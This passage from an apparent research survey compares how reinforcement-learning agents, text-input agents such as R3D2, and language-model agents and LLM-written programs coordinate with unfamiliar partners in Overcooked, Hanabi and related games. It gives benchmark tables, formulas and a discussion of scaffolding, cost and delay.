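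One study compared four ways of choosing partners and kitchens in a smaller version of the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, with five-by-five-cell kitchens. Each agent trained for a billion steps. The test used new partners and three kitchens not in the training set.

| Kitchens in training | Partners in training | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Copies of the agent (CEC) | 23.9 |
| Selected for learning | Half-random copies, as in E3T | 44.0 |
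| Random | Random mixtures | 49.9 |
| Selected together with the partner | Selected together with the kitchen | 58.9 |

The methods in the first and third rows both use random kitchens, so the difference between their scores shows the effect of varied partners, which roughly doubled the score. Selecting partners and kitchens together added another 9 points. These results support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion with a different method and generator. They also suggest that combining CEC with E3T need not have failed, because the method in the second row mixes half-random partners with varied kitchens and still beats CEC. All four methods scored poorly in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone. The best averaged 17 points there, less than one soup per episode.

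The version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 adds tests in another foraging game, where the method also outperformed the other methods tested.

### Open-ended training before the kitchen studies

Training across a vast range of environments predates the kitchen studies. In 2021 DeepMind introduced XLand, a computer-generated 3D world in which up to three players move around and handle coloured objects. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents there on about 700,000 different games. Some games were cooperative, some were competitive, and many mixed the two.

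XLand agents received their goal as part of their input. A goal combined simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and the agent earned a point for every step that the conditions held. The same network could therefore play either role in hide-and-seek, depending on whether its goal was to see the other player or to stay out of that player's sight.

Random variety was not enough in XLand either, because most random tasks were too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from. The software therefore tested each new task first and kept it only if the agent did not already do well at it but did better than a player that moved at random. In one experiment, removing this filter from an already simplified version of the training method reduced scores on the harder test tasks by about 65 per cent.

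The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had not trained on. This was a low standard, because a single point in a two-minute game was enough to meet it. On a set of hand-designed tasks, the agent scored 39 per cent of the highest conceivable total. After another 30 minutes of training on each task, it scored 77 per cent, while agents trained from scratch for the same time usually earned nothing.

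Stooke and colleagues also tested whether their agent would cooperate. In a version of the game of chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate the other, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself as training went on. With much less experienced partners, it tended to dominate. At first it failed a task that required reasoning about its partner. The partner followed the agent around, so the agent only had to walk to a particular floor to lead it there, but it never did. After 30 minutes of practice, it could do this consistently.

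XLand varied the map, the goal and the other players, but objects and controls always worked the same way. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, introduced a new version with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks and rules that differed between them. In one task, for example, a purple cube might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube when the two came close together. The software could hide some or all of these rules from the agent.

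The agent had several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them, while its weights stayed fixed. It learned to experiment in its first attempts and use what it found in later ones. In new tasks, it adapted within minutes, about as quickly as people who had practised the game. This worked with a network that could look back over a long record of its own experience, but not with an ordinary recurrent network. Agents trained by reinforcement learning can therefore adapt to new rules if the rules vary enough in training, although all the rules in XLand came from one simple system the designers had written.

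The kitchen studies are much narrower in this respect. Jha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues vary only the starting situation and keep the actions, transition function and reward fixed. The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge also varies only the layout. Jha and colleagues' generator can produce more than $10^{17}$ kitchens, but in all of them two cooks use the same six actions to make the same onion soup.

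## New rules and new formats: agents that cannot be told the task

A new kitchen changes the network's input numbers but not what each number stands for. New rules or extra players can also change what the numbers stand for. A standard RL policy takes a fixed-length list of numbers and returns one value or probability for each action on a fixed list. The designers choose both lists before training, so a new game may not fit the network. Even if it does, nothing in the input describes the new rules.

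### From two players to five

Hanabi shows the first problem clearly, because the rules hardly change with the number of players. In PettingZoo, a software library of multi-agent games, the input for the standard two-player game is a list of 658 numbers covering the tokens, the stacks, the deck, the discards and the teammate's hand. Each visible card takes up 25 entries, one for every combination of colour and rank, with a 1 for the card's own combination and zeros for the rest.

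The number of possible moves also grows, from 20 with two players to 48 with five. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the number for each player as $2h + 10(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of players and $h$ is the number of cards each player holds.

| Players | Teammates' cards in view | Input entries for those cards | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|
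| 2 | 5 | 125 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 250 | 30 |
| 4 | 12 | 300 | 38 |
| 5 | 16 | 400 | 48 |

The extra cards also push every later entry further down the list, so a position that describes the deck in a two-player game can describe a card in someone's hand in a five-player game.

Designers could make both lists long enough for five players from the start and fill the unused entries with zeros. The network would then accept either game, but practice with two players would not prepare it for five. Training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights for an input that is always zero keep their random starting values. The outputs for hints to a third, fourth or fifth player get no useful training either, because those moves are never legal.

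In the thesis proposal *Multi-Agent Language Models*, Vaithilingam Sudhakar (2024) points out that researchers therefore have to restart training for each number of players, which can take weeks or months.

Changing a rule causes a different problem. If players had to build each stack from 5 down to 1, the same 658 inputs and 20 moves would still work. But an agent trained under the old rules would keep trying to play its 1s first, because its input doesn't include the stacking order. This limit comes from the usual design rather than from reinforcement learning itself, since agents in XLand and the Neural MMO competition learned to use a goal included in their input.

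### A Hanabi agent with text input

Sudhakar and colleagues replaced both lists with text. Their agent, R3D2, receives a short description of the game that gives the number of hint and life tokens, the height of each stack, the cards in the teammates' hands, and what the player knows about its own cards. For example, "Green X" means a card that the player knows is green but whose rank it doesn't know. When another player joins, the description adds that player's hand and the hints they have received, and the rest of the format stays the same.

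Moves are also short phrases, such as "reveal blue 2" for pointing out player 2's blue cards. One part of the network turns the description of the game $s$ into a list of numbers $f(s)$, and another turns each legal move $a$ into a list $g(a)$ of the same length. In the design that R3D2 builds on, the value of a move is

$$Q(s,a) = f(s) \cdot g(a),$$

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With invented numbers, if $f(s) = (2, 1)$, "play card 1" is $(3, -1)$ and "reveal blue 2" is $(1, 2)$, the two moves have values of 5 and 4, so the agent plays the card. R3D2 multiplies the lists in the same way but passes the results through further layers instead of simply adding them up.

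The network no longer needs a separate output for each move. It can compute a value for "reveal blue 5" even if it has only played with two people. The phrase differs from a familiar one by a single number. But every legal move needs its own pass through the second part of the network.

Both parts begin with two layers of TinyBERT, a small pretrained language model, followed by a recurrent network. The agents learn through ordinary self-play, using the same squared-error method as earlier Hanabi agents. Sudhakar and colleagues trained some agents on games with a fixed number of players and others on a mixture of games with two to five players. The mixed-game agents had the same total training.

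### Changing the number of players

To test R3D2 with a new number of players, the researchers formed mixed teams. In a five-player game, for example, some seats went to agents trained with five players and the rest to agents trained with two. R3D2 agents transferred well in these tests. Agents trained in larger games generally did better when joining a game of a new size than agents trained in smaller ones. The agents trained on all four team sizes reached competitive scores in each and played well with agents trained on only one.

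These results show that an agent can join a team of a new size, but every team also contained at least one agent trained for that size. The average for five-player games includes teams in which four of the five agents were trained for five players. A team made up entirely of agents trained for two players might do much worse in a five-player game.

### R3D2 with other kinds of agent

Sudhakar and colleagues also paired R3D2 with agents from other training methods in two-player games. The table gives averages over three training runs of each method, calculated from the scores they report for individual pairs.

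| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | With self-play agents | With other-play agents | With off-belief agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.7 | 15.8 | – | 15.4 | 3.6 |
| Other-play | 23.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | – | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.2 | 24.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 | – |
| R3D2, trained with two players | 23.7 | 23.7 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| R3D2, trained with two to five | 21.2 | 20.7 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 9.3 |

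R3D2 agents trained for two players have no gap between their self-play and cross-play scores, although they learned by self-play and the designers never listed the game's symmetries. Ordinary self-play agents, by contrast, lose about eight points when they play with agents from other runs. This result counts against the view that self-play by itself makes agents incompatible.

R3D2 scores much lower when its partner was trained by another method. Sudhakar and colleagues conclude that it is more robust than methods designed for zero-shot coordination, and it does score higher than off-belief learning when the partner is a self-play or other-play agent. But self-play and other-play agents score 15.4 with each other, more than twice what R3D2 scores with either. R3D2's best score with another method, 10.8, is less than half its cross-play score. Like high-entropy training, R3D2 seems to lead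 separate runs to the same way of playing, which other agents don't necessarily share.

Training with more team sizes made little difference here. It raised the scores with self-play and other-play agents by less than half a point and lowered the score with off-belief agents by 1.5 points.

### What made the difference?

R3D2 differs from a standard Hanabi agent in three ways: it takes text input, it computes values from descriptions of the moves, and part of its network is pretrained. To separate the effects, Sudhakar and colleagues trained an agent with text input but an ordinary fixed list of outputs. In cross-play it did better than the standard agent but worse than R3D2. It also transferred less well than R3D2 between team sizes, especially from games with many moves to games with fewer. The text input therefore helps, and so does computing values from descriptions of the moves.

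The effect of pretraining is less clear. R3D2 learned much faster with a pretrained TinyBERT than with the same network starting from random weights. But this experiment compared learning speed in two-player games, so it doesn't show whether an agent without pretraining would also have closed the cross-play gap. TinyBERT also had to be updated frequently during training, so language pretraining alone was not enough for Hanabi.

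Reinforcement learning was also important. Other small language models were trained to imitate 44,000 moves by an off-belief learning agent, and the best averaged only about 10 points, far below R3D2.

Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text helps because two situations that differ only in card colours have almost the same description. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because swapping two colours also leaves most of the standard list of numbers unchanged. The pretrained model may treat colour words as similar from the start, while the entries for different colours in a list of numbers have nothing in common until training connects them. None of their experiments tests this directly.

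Input can also be given a more general structure without using text. *Field-Time Transformers* (2026) describes a network that groups Hanabi's input into ten "fields" with a common format, one for each of the five colours and five ranks. The network gets the value of a hint from the field for the colour or rank the hint names. However, each field needs one output per teammate, so the number of outputs still depends on the number of players.

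R3D2 also can't be told about a change in the rules. Its text input describes the cards and tokens but not how the game works. Adding a sentence saying that stacks now run from 5 to 1 would probably not help, because the agent was never trained to connect such sentences with changes in what earns points. A large language model may be able to use such an instruction without training on the game. *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?* tests 17 of these models in games with two to five players.

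### Agents that talk to one another

Agents that share a language might work better with strangers. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that learned a small language from scratch alongside their task. In one game, four agents with a limited view must find and catch two prey on a grid. A hand-written program correctly describes what an agent sees, such as the direction of a prey. The agents learn to produce these descriptions, interpret them as messages and act on them, all at the same time.

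The language helped within a team. Across five tasks, these agents outperformed agents that invented their own signals. In the prey game, agents performed better when they learned to describe what they saw, even if they could not send messages. Sending raw observations worked less well than using the language, although the observations contained more information.

Toquebiau and colleagues then mixed agents from separate training runs. The teams ranged from four agents that had trained together to four from different runs, and each combination played 25,000 games. The language-trained agents had the highest success rate in every combination, but it fell moderately as the teams became more mixed. A second kind of agent used its own numerical signals, which training pushed towards the meanings of the language descriptions. The success rate of these agents fell about as much as that of agents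 whose signals had no connection to language. Agents that never communicated did worst overall, though their success rate fell very little.

Agents that share a vocabulary can still fail to coordinate. If one agent reports a prey to the north, the others may understand the message but disagree about who should go. They may also have learned to react differently to the same message. When the researchers sent messages to agents from one team, the agents generally moved more often in the direction named. The effect of "west" was less clear because these agents already tended to move west without any message.

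The experiment shows that language alone is not enough to make independently trained agents fully compatible. It is weaker evidence about large language models, because its agents had a vocabulary of only a few words and no pretraining on human text.

### Learning one kitchen after another

One could keep training the same network whenever the task changes, instead of designing one for many tasks in advance, but it may lose its old skills. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in Overcooked with a benchmark that trains agents in up to 100 kitchens, one after another.

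MEAL keeps the input size constant by padding small kitchens with walls until they match the largest kitchen in the sequence. The agents train for 100 million steps in each kitchen and can't return to earlier ones. At the end, they play in all the kitchens again. A score of 1 means they deliver as much soup as an ideal cook working alone, so scores above 1 require effective cooperation.

The table shows results for sequences of 20 kitchens. The last column compares how quickly agents learned each new easy kitchen with how quickly a fresh agent learned it. Positive numbers mean that earlier training helped.

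| Training method | Easy kitchens | Medium kitchens | Hard kitchens | Effect on learning new easy kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training continued | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.32 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 | −0.58 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.13 | −0.21 |
| AGEM | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| PackNet | 1.75 | 1.38 | 1.29 | −0.05 |

With ordinary training, agents forgot almost everything they had learned in earlier kitchens. The updates depend only on experience in the current kitchen, so they can overwrite weights the agents still need for the earlier ones. The network has enough capacity for all 20 kitchens, since PackNet can retain them all by reserving part of the network for each one and freezing that part afterwards.

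EWC keeps the whole network in use but penalises changes to weights that were important before. If $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after an earlier kitchen and $F_i$ measures its importance there, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^*\right)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the usual training loss in the new kitchen and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary EWC adds another penalty after every kitchen, until the network can hardly change. On easy kitchens it scored 1.60 after 10 kitchens but only 0.23 after 100. The online version lets old penalties fade, and its score fell only from 1.55 to 1.45.

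Remembering old kitchens did little to help agents with new ones. Nearly all the numbers in the last column are negative, which means the agents learned new kitchens more slowly than an agent starting from scratch would. But the order of the kitchens may matter. Agents scored 0.65 in hard kitchens after training in easy and medium ones, compared with 0.33 after training only in hard ones, although the error margins were wide.

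In Jha and colleagues' cross-environment training, by contrast, each update draws on many kitchens, which discourages rules that work in only one. When an agent trains in one kitchen at a time, such a rule is enough until training there ends.

The agents in MEAL also need to be told which kitchen they are in. The network has a separate set of outputs for each kitchen, and the software selects the right set by the kitchen's number. When Tomilin and colleagues tested three of the methods without these separate outputs, scores fell to about a third of what they had been. The number works for kitchens where the agent has trained, but it doesn't describe the kitchen, so it doesn't help in a new one.

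### New partners, larger teams and new rules

Agents can also forget how to cooperate with earlier partners. Tomilin and colleagues trained an agent with eight different partners in turn, for 100 million steps each. With ordinary training, its score with a partner collapsed almost as soon as it started training with the next. Online EWC preserved much more of its ability to work with earlier partners.

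Larger teams were generally harder to train and forgot more. In medium kitchens with online EWC, forgetting rose from 0.06 with two cooks to 0.82 with four, where zero means that scores didn't fall.

Agents can change how they work together even when their score stays stable. The researchers measured how differently the two cooks behaved, as a rough sign of whether they had separate roles. With EWC in easy kitchens, the forgetting measure was 0.01 for soup deliveries but 0.58 for this difference in behaviour. The cooks had become more alike while delivering almost as much soup. Two cooks can share the work well without fixed roles, so this isn't necessarily a failure, but it could matter to a partner who relies on the old division of labour.

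MEAL can also change the rules from one kitchen to the next. When the number of onions needed for a soup varied between one and five, online EWC's score in easy kitchens fell only from 1.61 to 1.59. Varying the cooking time between 10 and 30 steps lowered it to 1.55. However, the agents had 100 million steps to practise under each new set of rules, whereas a person could adjust after reading that the soup now needs four onions.

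## Language models that choose each move

A text agent can read the new rule too. If the designers add a sentence saying that a soup now needs four onions, that sentence becomes part of the input for every later decision. The model needs no practice under the new rule if it can connect the sentence with what it already knows about cooking.

### One decision in Overcooked

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes a text agent that combines a memory, a language model that does the reasoning, and a grounding module that carries out the chosen action.

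The memory supplies the text, which includes the rules, the goal and a few conventions that the prompt presents as already agreed with the partner. It also describes the kitchen, including which objects each cook can reach if a wall divides the room. Before each decision, the software adds the agent's earlier actions and a description of the current situation.

In one example, the agent, Alice, holds an onion, and its partner, Bob, has empty hands. The nearest pot contains one of the three onions it needs. The pot is six steps from Alice, and Bob is standing right beside it, in the way. Both cooks can reach a shared counter without moving. The text gives these distances and lists nine possible actions, such as putting the onion in a pot, putting it on a particular counter, waiting or moving away.

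The language model writes a brief explanation and picks one action from the list. Putting the onion on the shared counter would be a good choice here, because Bob could then add it to the pot. The action is listed but not marked as recommended, so the model has to infer that Bob is in a better position to finish the job.

The grounding module then turns the model's choice into moves, so the model doesn't have to choose between "left" and "up". If the model chooses to pick up an onion, for example, the module finds a route to the pile, moves the cook along it and selects "interact". The module also filters out actions that are impossible in the current situation.

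In a new kitchen, the software computes new distances and the model continues as before. A new game takes more work, because someone has to write its rules, a way to describe its situations and a new grounding module.

### The first broad comparison

Agashe and colleagues (2023, revised 2025) tested language-model agents without game-specific training in Overcooked, Hanabi and two chase games. When two copies of GPT-4-turbo played Overcooked together, they outscored the RL agents in three of the five standard kitchens, with 260 in Asymmetric Advantages, 180 in Forced Coordination and 160 in Counter Circuit. They scored lower than the best RL agent in the other two, with 173 against 217 in Cramped Room and 140 against 191 in Coordination Ring.

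The RL scores came from agents that Carroll and colleagues had trained in 2019. The ordinary self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues trained later scored higher than GPT-4-turbo in all five kitchens, though by only 3 points in Counter Circuit. GPT-4-turbo's lead therefore depended partly on being compared with weak RL agents, although it played well without practising.

In Hanabi, RL agents scored about 24 in self-play, while GPT-4-turbo scored 13.3. GPT-4-turbo needed two extra calls to reach that score, one to interpret the partner's last move and one to check the chosen action for fatal mistakes. Its score fell to 10.3 without the interpretation call. With neither call, it fell to 4.3 and the team lost all its lives in every game.

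The text agents had an advantage with unfamiliar partners. In Overcooked, Agashe and colleagues paired GPT-4-turbo with a model that imitated human players. GPT-4-turbo outscored an RL agent trained with another such model in nine of the ten combinations of kitchen and starting position. However, the researchers ran only one game per combination, and one extra soup adds 20 points to a score.

In Hanabi, GPT-4-turbo scored 15 when paired with first-level agents trained by off-belief learning and 12 with fourth-level ones, similar to its self-play score. An RL agent trained by self-play fell from 23.7 in self-play to 11.3 with the first-level agents and 8 with the fourth-level ones. GPT-4-turbo's self-play and cross-play scores barely differed, but this was partly because its self-play score was so low. Each average comes from three games.

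Agashe and colleagues also wrote 198 multiple-choice questions to find out what the models were getting wrong. They chose 66 difficult situations from the four games and wrote three questions about each:

- Environment questions tested whether the model understood the situation, for example by asking how many more onions a pot needed.
- Theory-of-mind questions asked what the partner intended to do or needed to know.
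- Joint-planning questions asked for the best next action.

GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80 per cent of the questions about the environment correctly, but no model reached 40 per cent on joint planning, which required deciding how to help. The low planning scores are consistent with GPT-4-turbo's good results in Overcooked, because the questions concentrated on unusual situations and most moves in a normal game are easier.

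### Predicting what the partner will do

Some text agents record their predictions about their partner. ProAgent, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) built for Overcooked, predicts what its partner intends to do before choosing its own next job. It later compares this prediction with what the partner did. If the prediction was wrong, the software corrects the record or marks the mistake, so that the model can take it into account next time.

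Zhang and colleagues tested ProAgent and five kinds of RL agent in every pairing. ProAgent had the highest average in eight of the ten combinations of kitchen and role. Predicting the partner helped, but general reasoning about the situation helped more. In Cramped Room, ProAgent scored 204 with both, 184 without the prediction, and 100 when the model had to name its next job immediately.

Hypothetical Minds, introduced by Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, considers several explanations of another player's behaviour at once. The language model writes each explanation in words, such as "this player always collects the same resource", and uses it to predict what the player will do next. The software gives each explanation a score $V$ and updates it after each prediction:

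$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V),$$

where $r$ is 1 if the prediction was correct and −1 if it was wrong. Once a score passes 0.7, the agent relies on that explanation. Starting from zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row, which bring the score to 0.76. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23, so the agent can quickly reconsider if the other player changes strategy.

Cross and colleagues tested Hypothetical Minds, using GPT-4, in four Melting Pot games. In one, a cooking game set in a kitchen much like Asymmetric Advantages, Hypothetical Minds averaged 628 points with a skilled partner, while a PPO agent averaged 244. With an unhelpful partner, Hypothetical Minds averaged 427 and the PPO agent scored zero. Cross and colleagues explain that the PPO agent had learned through self-play to do only its own share of the work.

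The margin over PPO is large partly because RL agents do so badly in Melting Pot's cooking games. A more specialised RL agent called OPRE scored below 65 with every partner, including the skilled one, so it had probably not learned to cook properly. OPRE did much better in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players walk around collecting resources and their interests partly conflict, outscoring Hypothetical Minds in eight of ten tests. The language model often identified the other player's strategy correctly, but wasted time walking across the map for resources when there were closer ones.

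*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that estimates how deeply its partner reasons about others. When it played Overcooked with a planning program or an RL agent, it mostly concluded that its partner was not reasoning about it at all. A language-model agent can therefore adapt its reasoning to a simpler partner.

### Newer tests in Overcooked

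More recent results are less favourable to these agents. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran ProAgent again in the five standard kitchens. This time it beat all the RL and imitation agents in only five of the ten combinations of kitchen and role. Those agents all dated from 2023 or earlier.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) used harder kitchens, where cooks also chop ingredients, grill meat and wash dishes. The test partners were 12 RL agents trained to prefer particular jobs. The table compares two recent RL methods, GAMMA and TALENTS, with ProAgent, Hypothetical Minds and a new text agent called BayesBeliefAgent.

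| Agent | Open kitchen | Ring kitchen | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS (RL) | 904 | 1,064 | 42 |
| GAMMA (RL) | 747 | 879 | 55 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 486 | 284 | 4 |
| ProAgent with GPT-4o | 556 | 248 | 3 |
| ProAgent with GPT-5.2 | 530 | 236 | 3 |
| BayesBeliefAgent with GPT-4o | 1,097 | 467 | 14 |
| BayesBeliefAgent with GPT-5.2 | 1,080 | 487 | 18 |

*Average rewards over three groups of partners, calculated from the scores for each group.*

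ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds scored well below both RL methods in every kitchen. BayesBeliefAgent did best in the open kitchen but trailed the RL agents in the other two. The scores varied widely between games, so small differences in the table mean little. The RL methods also had the advantage of training for these kitchens, so the comparison tests them with new partners but not new layouts. Even so, the text agents' earlier lead over RL agents doesn't extend to harder kitchens and stronger RL methods.

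Goel and colleagues found that ProAgent's main problem was failing to act on correct predictions about its partner. In the open kitchen, it identified the partner's current job correctly 78 per cent of the time. But in 41 per cent of the decisions where it was right, it still chose or continued a job that didn't fit, such as one the partner was already doing. BayesBeliefAgent identified the job about as accurately, at 79 per cent, but made this mistake half as often.

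The improvement came from a small statistical module that decides when to interrupt the agent. It keeps a probability $b(\psi)$ for each job $\psi$ that the partner might be doing, and updates it from the partner's recent moves $a_1, \dots, a_k$:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\psi) \propto b_{\text{old}}(\psi) \prod_{l=1}^{k} P(a_l \mid \psi).$$

If the partner walks away from the sink, for example, "washing dishes" becomes less likely. When the partner's moves contradict a stable, high-confidence estimate, the module stops the agent's current job and prompts the language model for a new plan.

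### Newer tests in Hanabi

Language models' scores in Hanabi have improved. In early 2025, Sudhakar and colleagues concluded from their own tests that language models could not play properly without learning to coordinate. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) then tested 17 models in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, with ten games for each team size. They scored lost games by the number of cards played before the team lost its last life.

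With a minimal prompt, the models trained to reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, while the other models scored below 10. GPT-4-turbo had needed two extra calls per move to score above 13. A richer prompt added playing advice, a list of what each card could still be, and an instruction to estimate probabilities. With it, the best models averaged about 15 to 18 points.

These scores are below those of experienced players, who get about 18 to 23. They are also below those of R3D2, the RL agent with text input, which scores at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five. But a language model can switch between team sizes without further training. The best models usually did somewhat worse in larger teams, although the decline was smaller than for agents trained specifically for Hanabi. All the models in this study are from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger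 ones have appeared since.

Ramesh and colleagues also mixed Grok-3-mini, which scored 14.9 in self-play, with o4-mini, which scored 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored between these two values, without the sharp drop common among self-play RL agents. One pair of models is too little evidence for a general rule, especially as both had the same scaffold.

### How much does the scaffold contribute?

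The main objection to these results is that people have already solved part of the task for the model, so some of the useful cooperative behaviour doesn't come from the model itself. ProAgent finds its way with a search program built into Overcooked, which looks for another route if a partner blocks the first. If there is no clear goal, the cook moves at random, which Zhang and colleagues say helps it get out of deadlocks with RL partners.

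Similarly, the Hanabi prompt that Agashe and colleagues used lists the next playable card for each colour, because the models often got this wrong themselves. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that people had to design the scaffold for Hypothetical Minds and write the rules into its prompts. BayesBeliefAgent chooses from a fixed set of jobs that its designers defined by hand.

Several experiments show how much this help matters. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of ProAgent that checks whether a job is possible and explains failures to the model, ProAgent's success rate fell to 20 per cent. Goel and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 made almost no difference to the average scores of either ProAgent or BayesBeliefAgent. But when both used the same model, BayesBeliefAgent averaged nearly twice as many points as ProAgent.

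Models do much worse when they have to control each step. In *VS-BENCH*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that can read images, scoring them from 0 for random play to 100 for nearly ideal play. The best score in Overcooked was about 17, compared with 57 in Hanabi, which requires no navigation. Random guessing predicted a partner's next action in Overcooked one time in six, which suggests that the models had to choose among the six basic moves. Replacing images with text in three of the benchmark's games raised scores only slightly, so reading images was probably not the main difficulty.

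The scaffold can't explain all of the agents' performance, though. With the same scaffold in Cramped Room, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 33 and GPT-4-turbo scored 173. In the two chase games, Agashe and colleagues also tested a simple program that always made the move that looked best at the time. The program caught the adversary in half its games and never escaped from it, while GPT-4-turbo caught the adversary every time and escaped in 83 per cent of games. The Hanabi results with minimal prompts are further evidence that the models themselves contribute substantially to performance.

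RL agents also depend on human engineering. Carroll and colleagues gave theirs a carefully prepared input and extra rewards for useful actions. But those agents had to learn to navigate, while text agents in the same kitchens could leave navigation to a search program that works on any map. A text agent's success in a new kitchen is therefore partly due to the search program. A fairer comparison would let an RL agent choose from the same high-level actions, or test a simple hand-written agent that uses the same search program.

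A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always help, either. The richer Hanabi prompt lowered the scores of nearly all the models that were not trained for long reasoning. Ramesh and colleagues also had models keep their own notes on the game instead of giving them the list of possible cards. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell by only about 1.2 points, while those of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by about 3.7, so some models can do this tracking themselves better than others.

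Hayler and colleagues argue that specialised scaffolds pose a further problem for cooperation with strangers, because independently developed agents are unlikely to share one. They therefore test text agents with simple scaffolds in very small games.

### Cost and delay

Even a good text agent may be too slow to be useful. In one Melting Pot game, running Hypothetical Minds with GPT-4 for 1,000 steps took about 45 minutes and cost about $10, or roughly 2.7 seconds and one cent per step. With GPT-3.5, it took 24 minutes and cost about $1, but the agent played worse. These are 2024 figures, and a current model could be much cheaper.

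The delay matters less in a simulator, which can wait for the model to answer. A person in a real kitchen keeps moving, so the description the model received may be out of date by the time it replies. Agashe and colleagues consider text agents too slow for real-time use. The cost was one reason they played only single games with the human-like partners, and it kept them from adding a separate step for reasoning about the partner in Overcooked.

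One remedy is to call the model less often. ProAgent has the model choose a whole job at a time, such as filling a dish with soup, and its search program chooses the individual moves. It is hard to decide when to reconsider a job before it is finished. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent interrupted itself about twice per game and scored 1,533. When a language model was used to decide when to interrupt, the agent made 119 new plans per game and scored 1,480.

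A language model can also do all its reasoning before the game. Zhang and colleagues had one write a set of if-then rules that predict the partner's behaviour and choose the agent's next job. The rules averaged more points than ProAgent in all ten combinations of kitchen and role, and the delay during play was 97 per cent shorter than the average for two text agents. However, the model had improved the rules by testing them with partners, whereas ProAgent had no practice. The rules still relied on separate software to move the cook. Chirra and colleagues instead had a language model write the complete policy as a program.

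## Language models that write the policy as code

A finished program chooses its moves without calling the language model, so it avoids the delay and cost of a text agent. It also needs no game-specific scaffold. Chirra and colleagues found that such programs cooperate with independently written partners much better than RL agents do in OvercookedV2 and the card game Yokai, but the results are more mixed in Hanabi. The language model writes a new program for each game, so these results apply to a method for making agents rather than to a single agent that can play every game.

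### How the model writes a policy

The language model has up to two hours to write a program, test it in self-play and revise it, logging each revision. It uses a standard coding tool, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and its weights stay fixed.

The instructions tell the model to aim for the highest score with partner programs written in other sessions. The model can't measure that score because it has no access to those sessions. It may use self-play scores to check that its program can play the game, but the instructions warn against private conventions. An RL algorithm can only improve a score it can measure, so designers who want to discourage private conventions have to change the training itself, as in other-play. A language model can instead read the goal and reason about partners it has never played with.

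Chirra and colleagues ran six separate sessions for each model and game, with differently worded instructions. They then paired the six resulting programs in every combination and ran each pairing for 1,024 games. Claude Fable 5.1 submitted about eight versions per session for official testing, while GPT-5.6 Sol submitted about 25.

### Scores in OvercookedV2

The table gives cross-play scores in the six kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed to require communication. The RL scores also come from their experiments.

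| Kitchen | Self-play RL | State-augmented RL | Other-play | Fictitious co-play | GPT-6 Astra programs | Claude Fable 5.1 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
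| Test-Time Wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

In four of the six kitchens, Fable's programs scored higher with unfamiliar partners than self-play RL agents did with their training partners. The exceptions are the two Grounded Coordination kitchens, where the RL agents scored 154 and 164 in self-play. In those kitchens, agents that train together can invent a signal and avoid the five-point penalty for pressing the button that shows the recipe.

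The programs were not perfectly compatible. In Test-Time Wide, the score for Astra's programs fell from 214 in self-play to 177 in cross-play, and the score for Claude Opus 5's fell from 209 to 120. Programs written by different models also worked together, and every combination of the main models beat the best RL cross-play score in OvercookedV2. Combining Astra's programs with Fable's was the most successful.

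The RL agents in this comparison could have been stronger. It omits off-belief learning and high-entropy training, which almost closed the gap in Hanabi. Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well in the Grounded Coordination kitchens, because it should learn to use the button. Their fictitious co-play agents scored below 100 even in self-play, so they had not learned to cook well. Chirra and colleagues added two other population-based methods, but the better one reached only 83 in the ring-shaped Grounded Coordination kitchen, and neither scored above 17 anywhere else.

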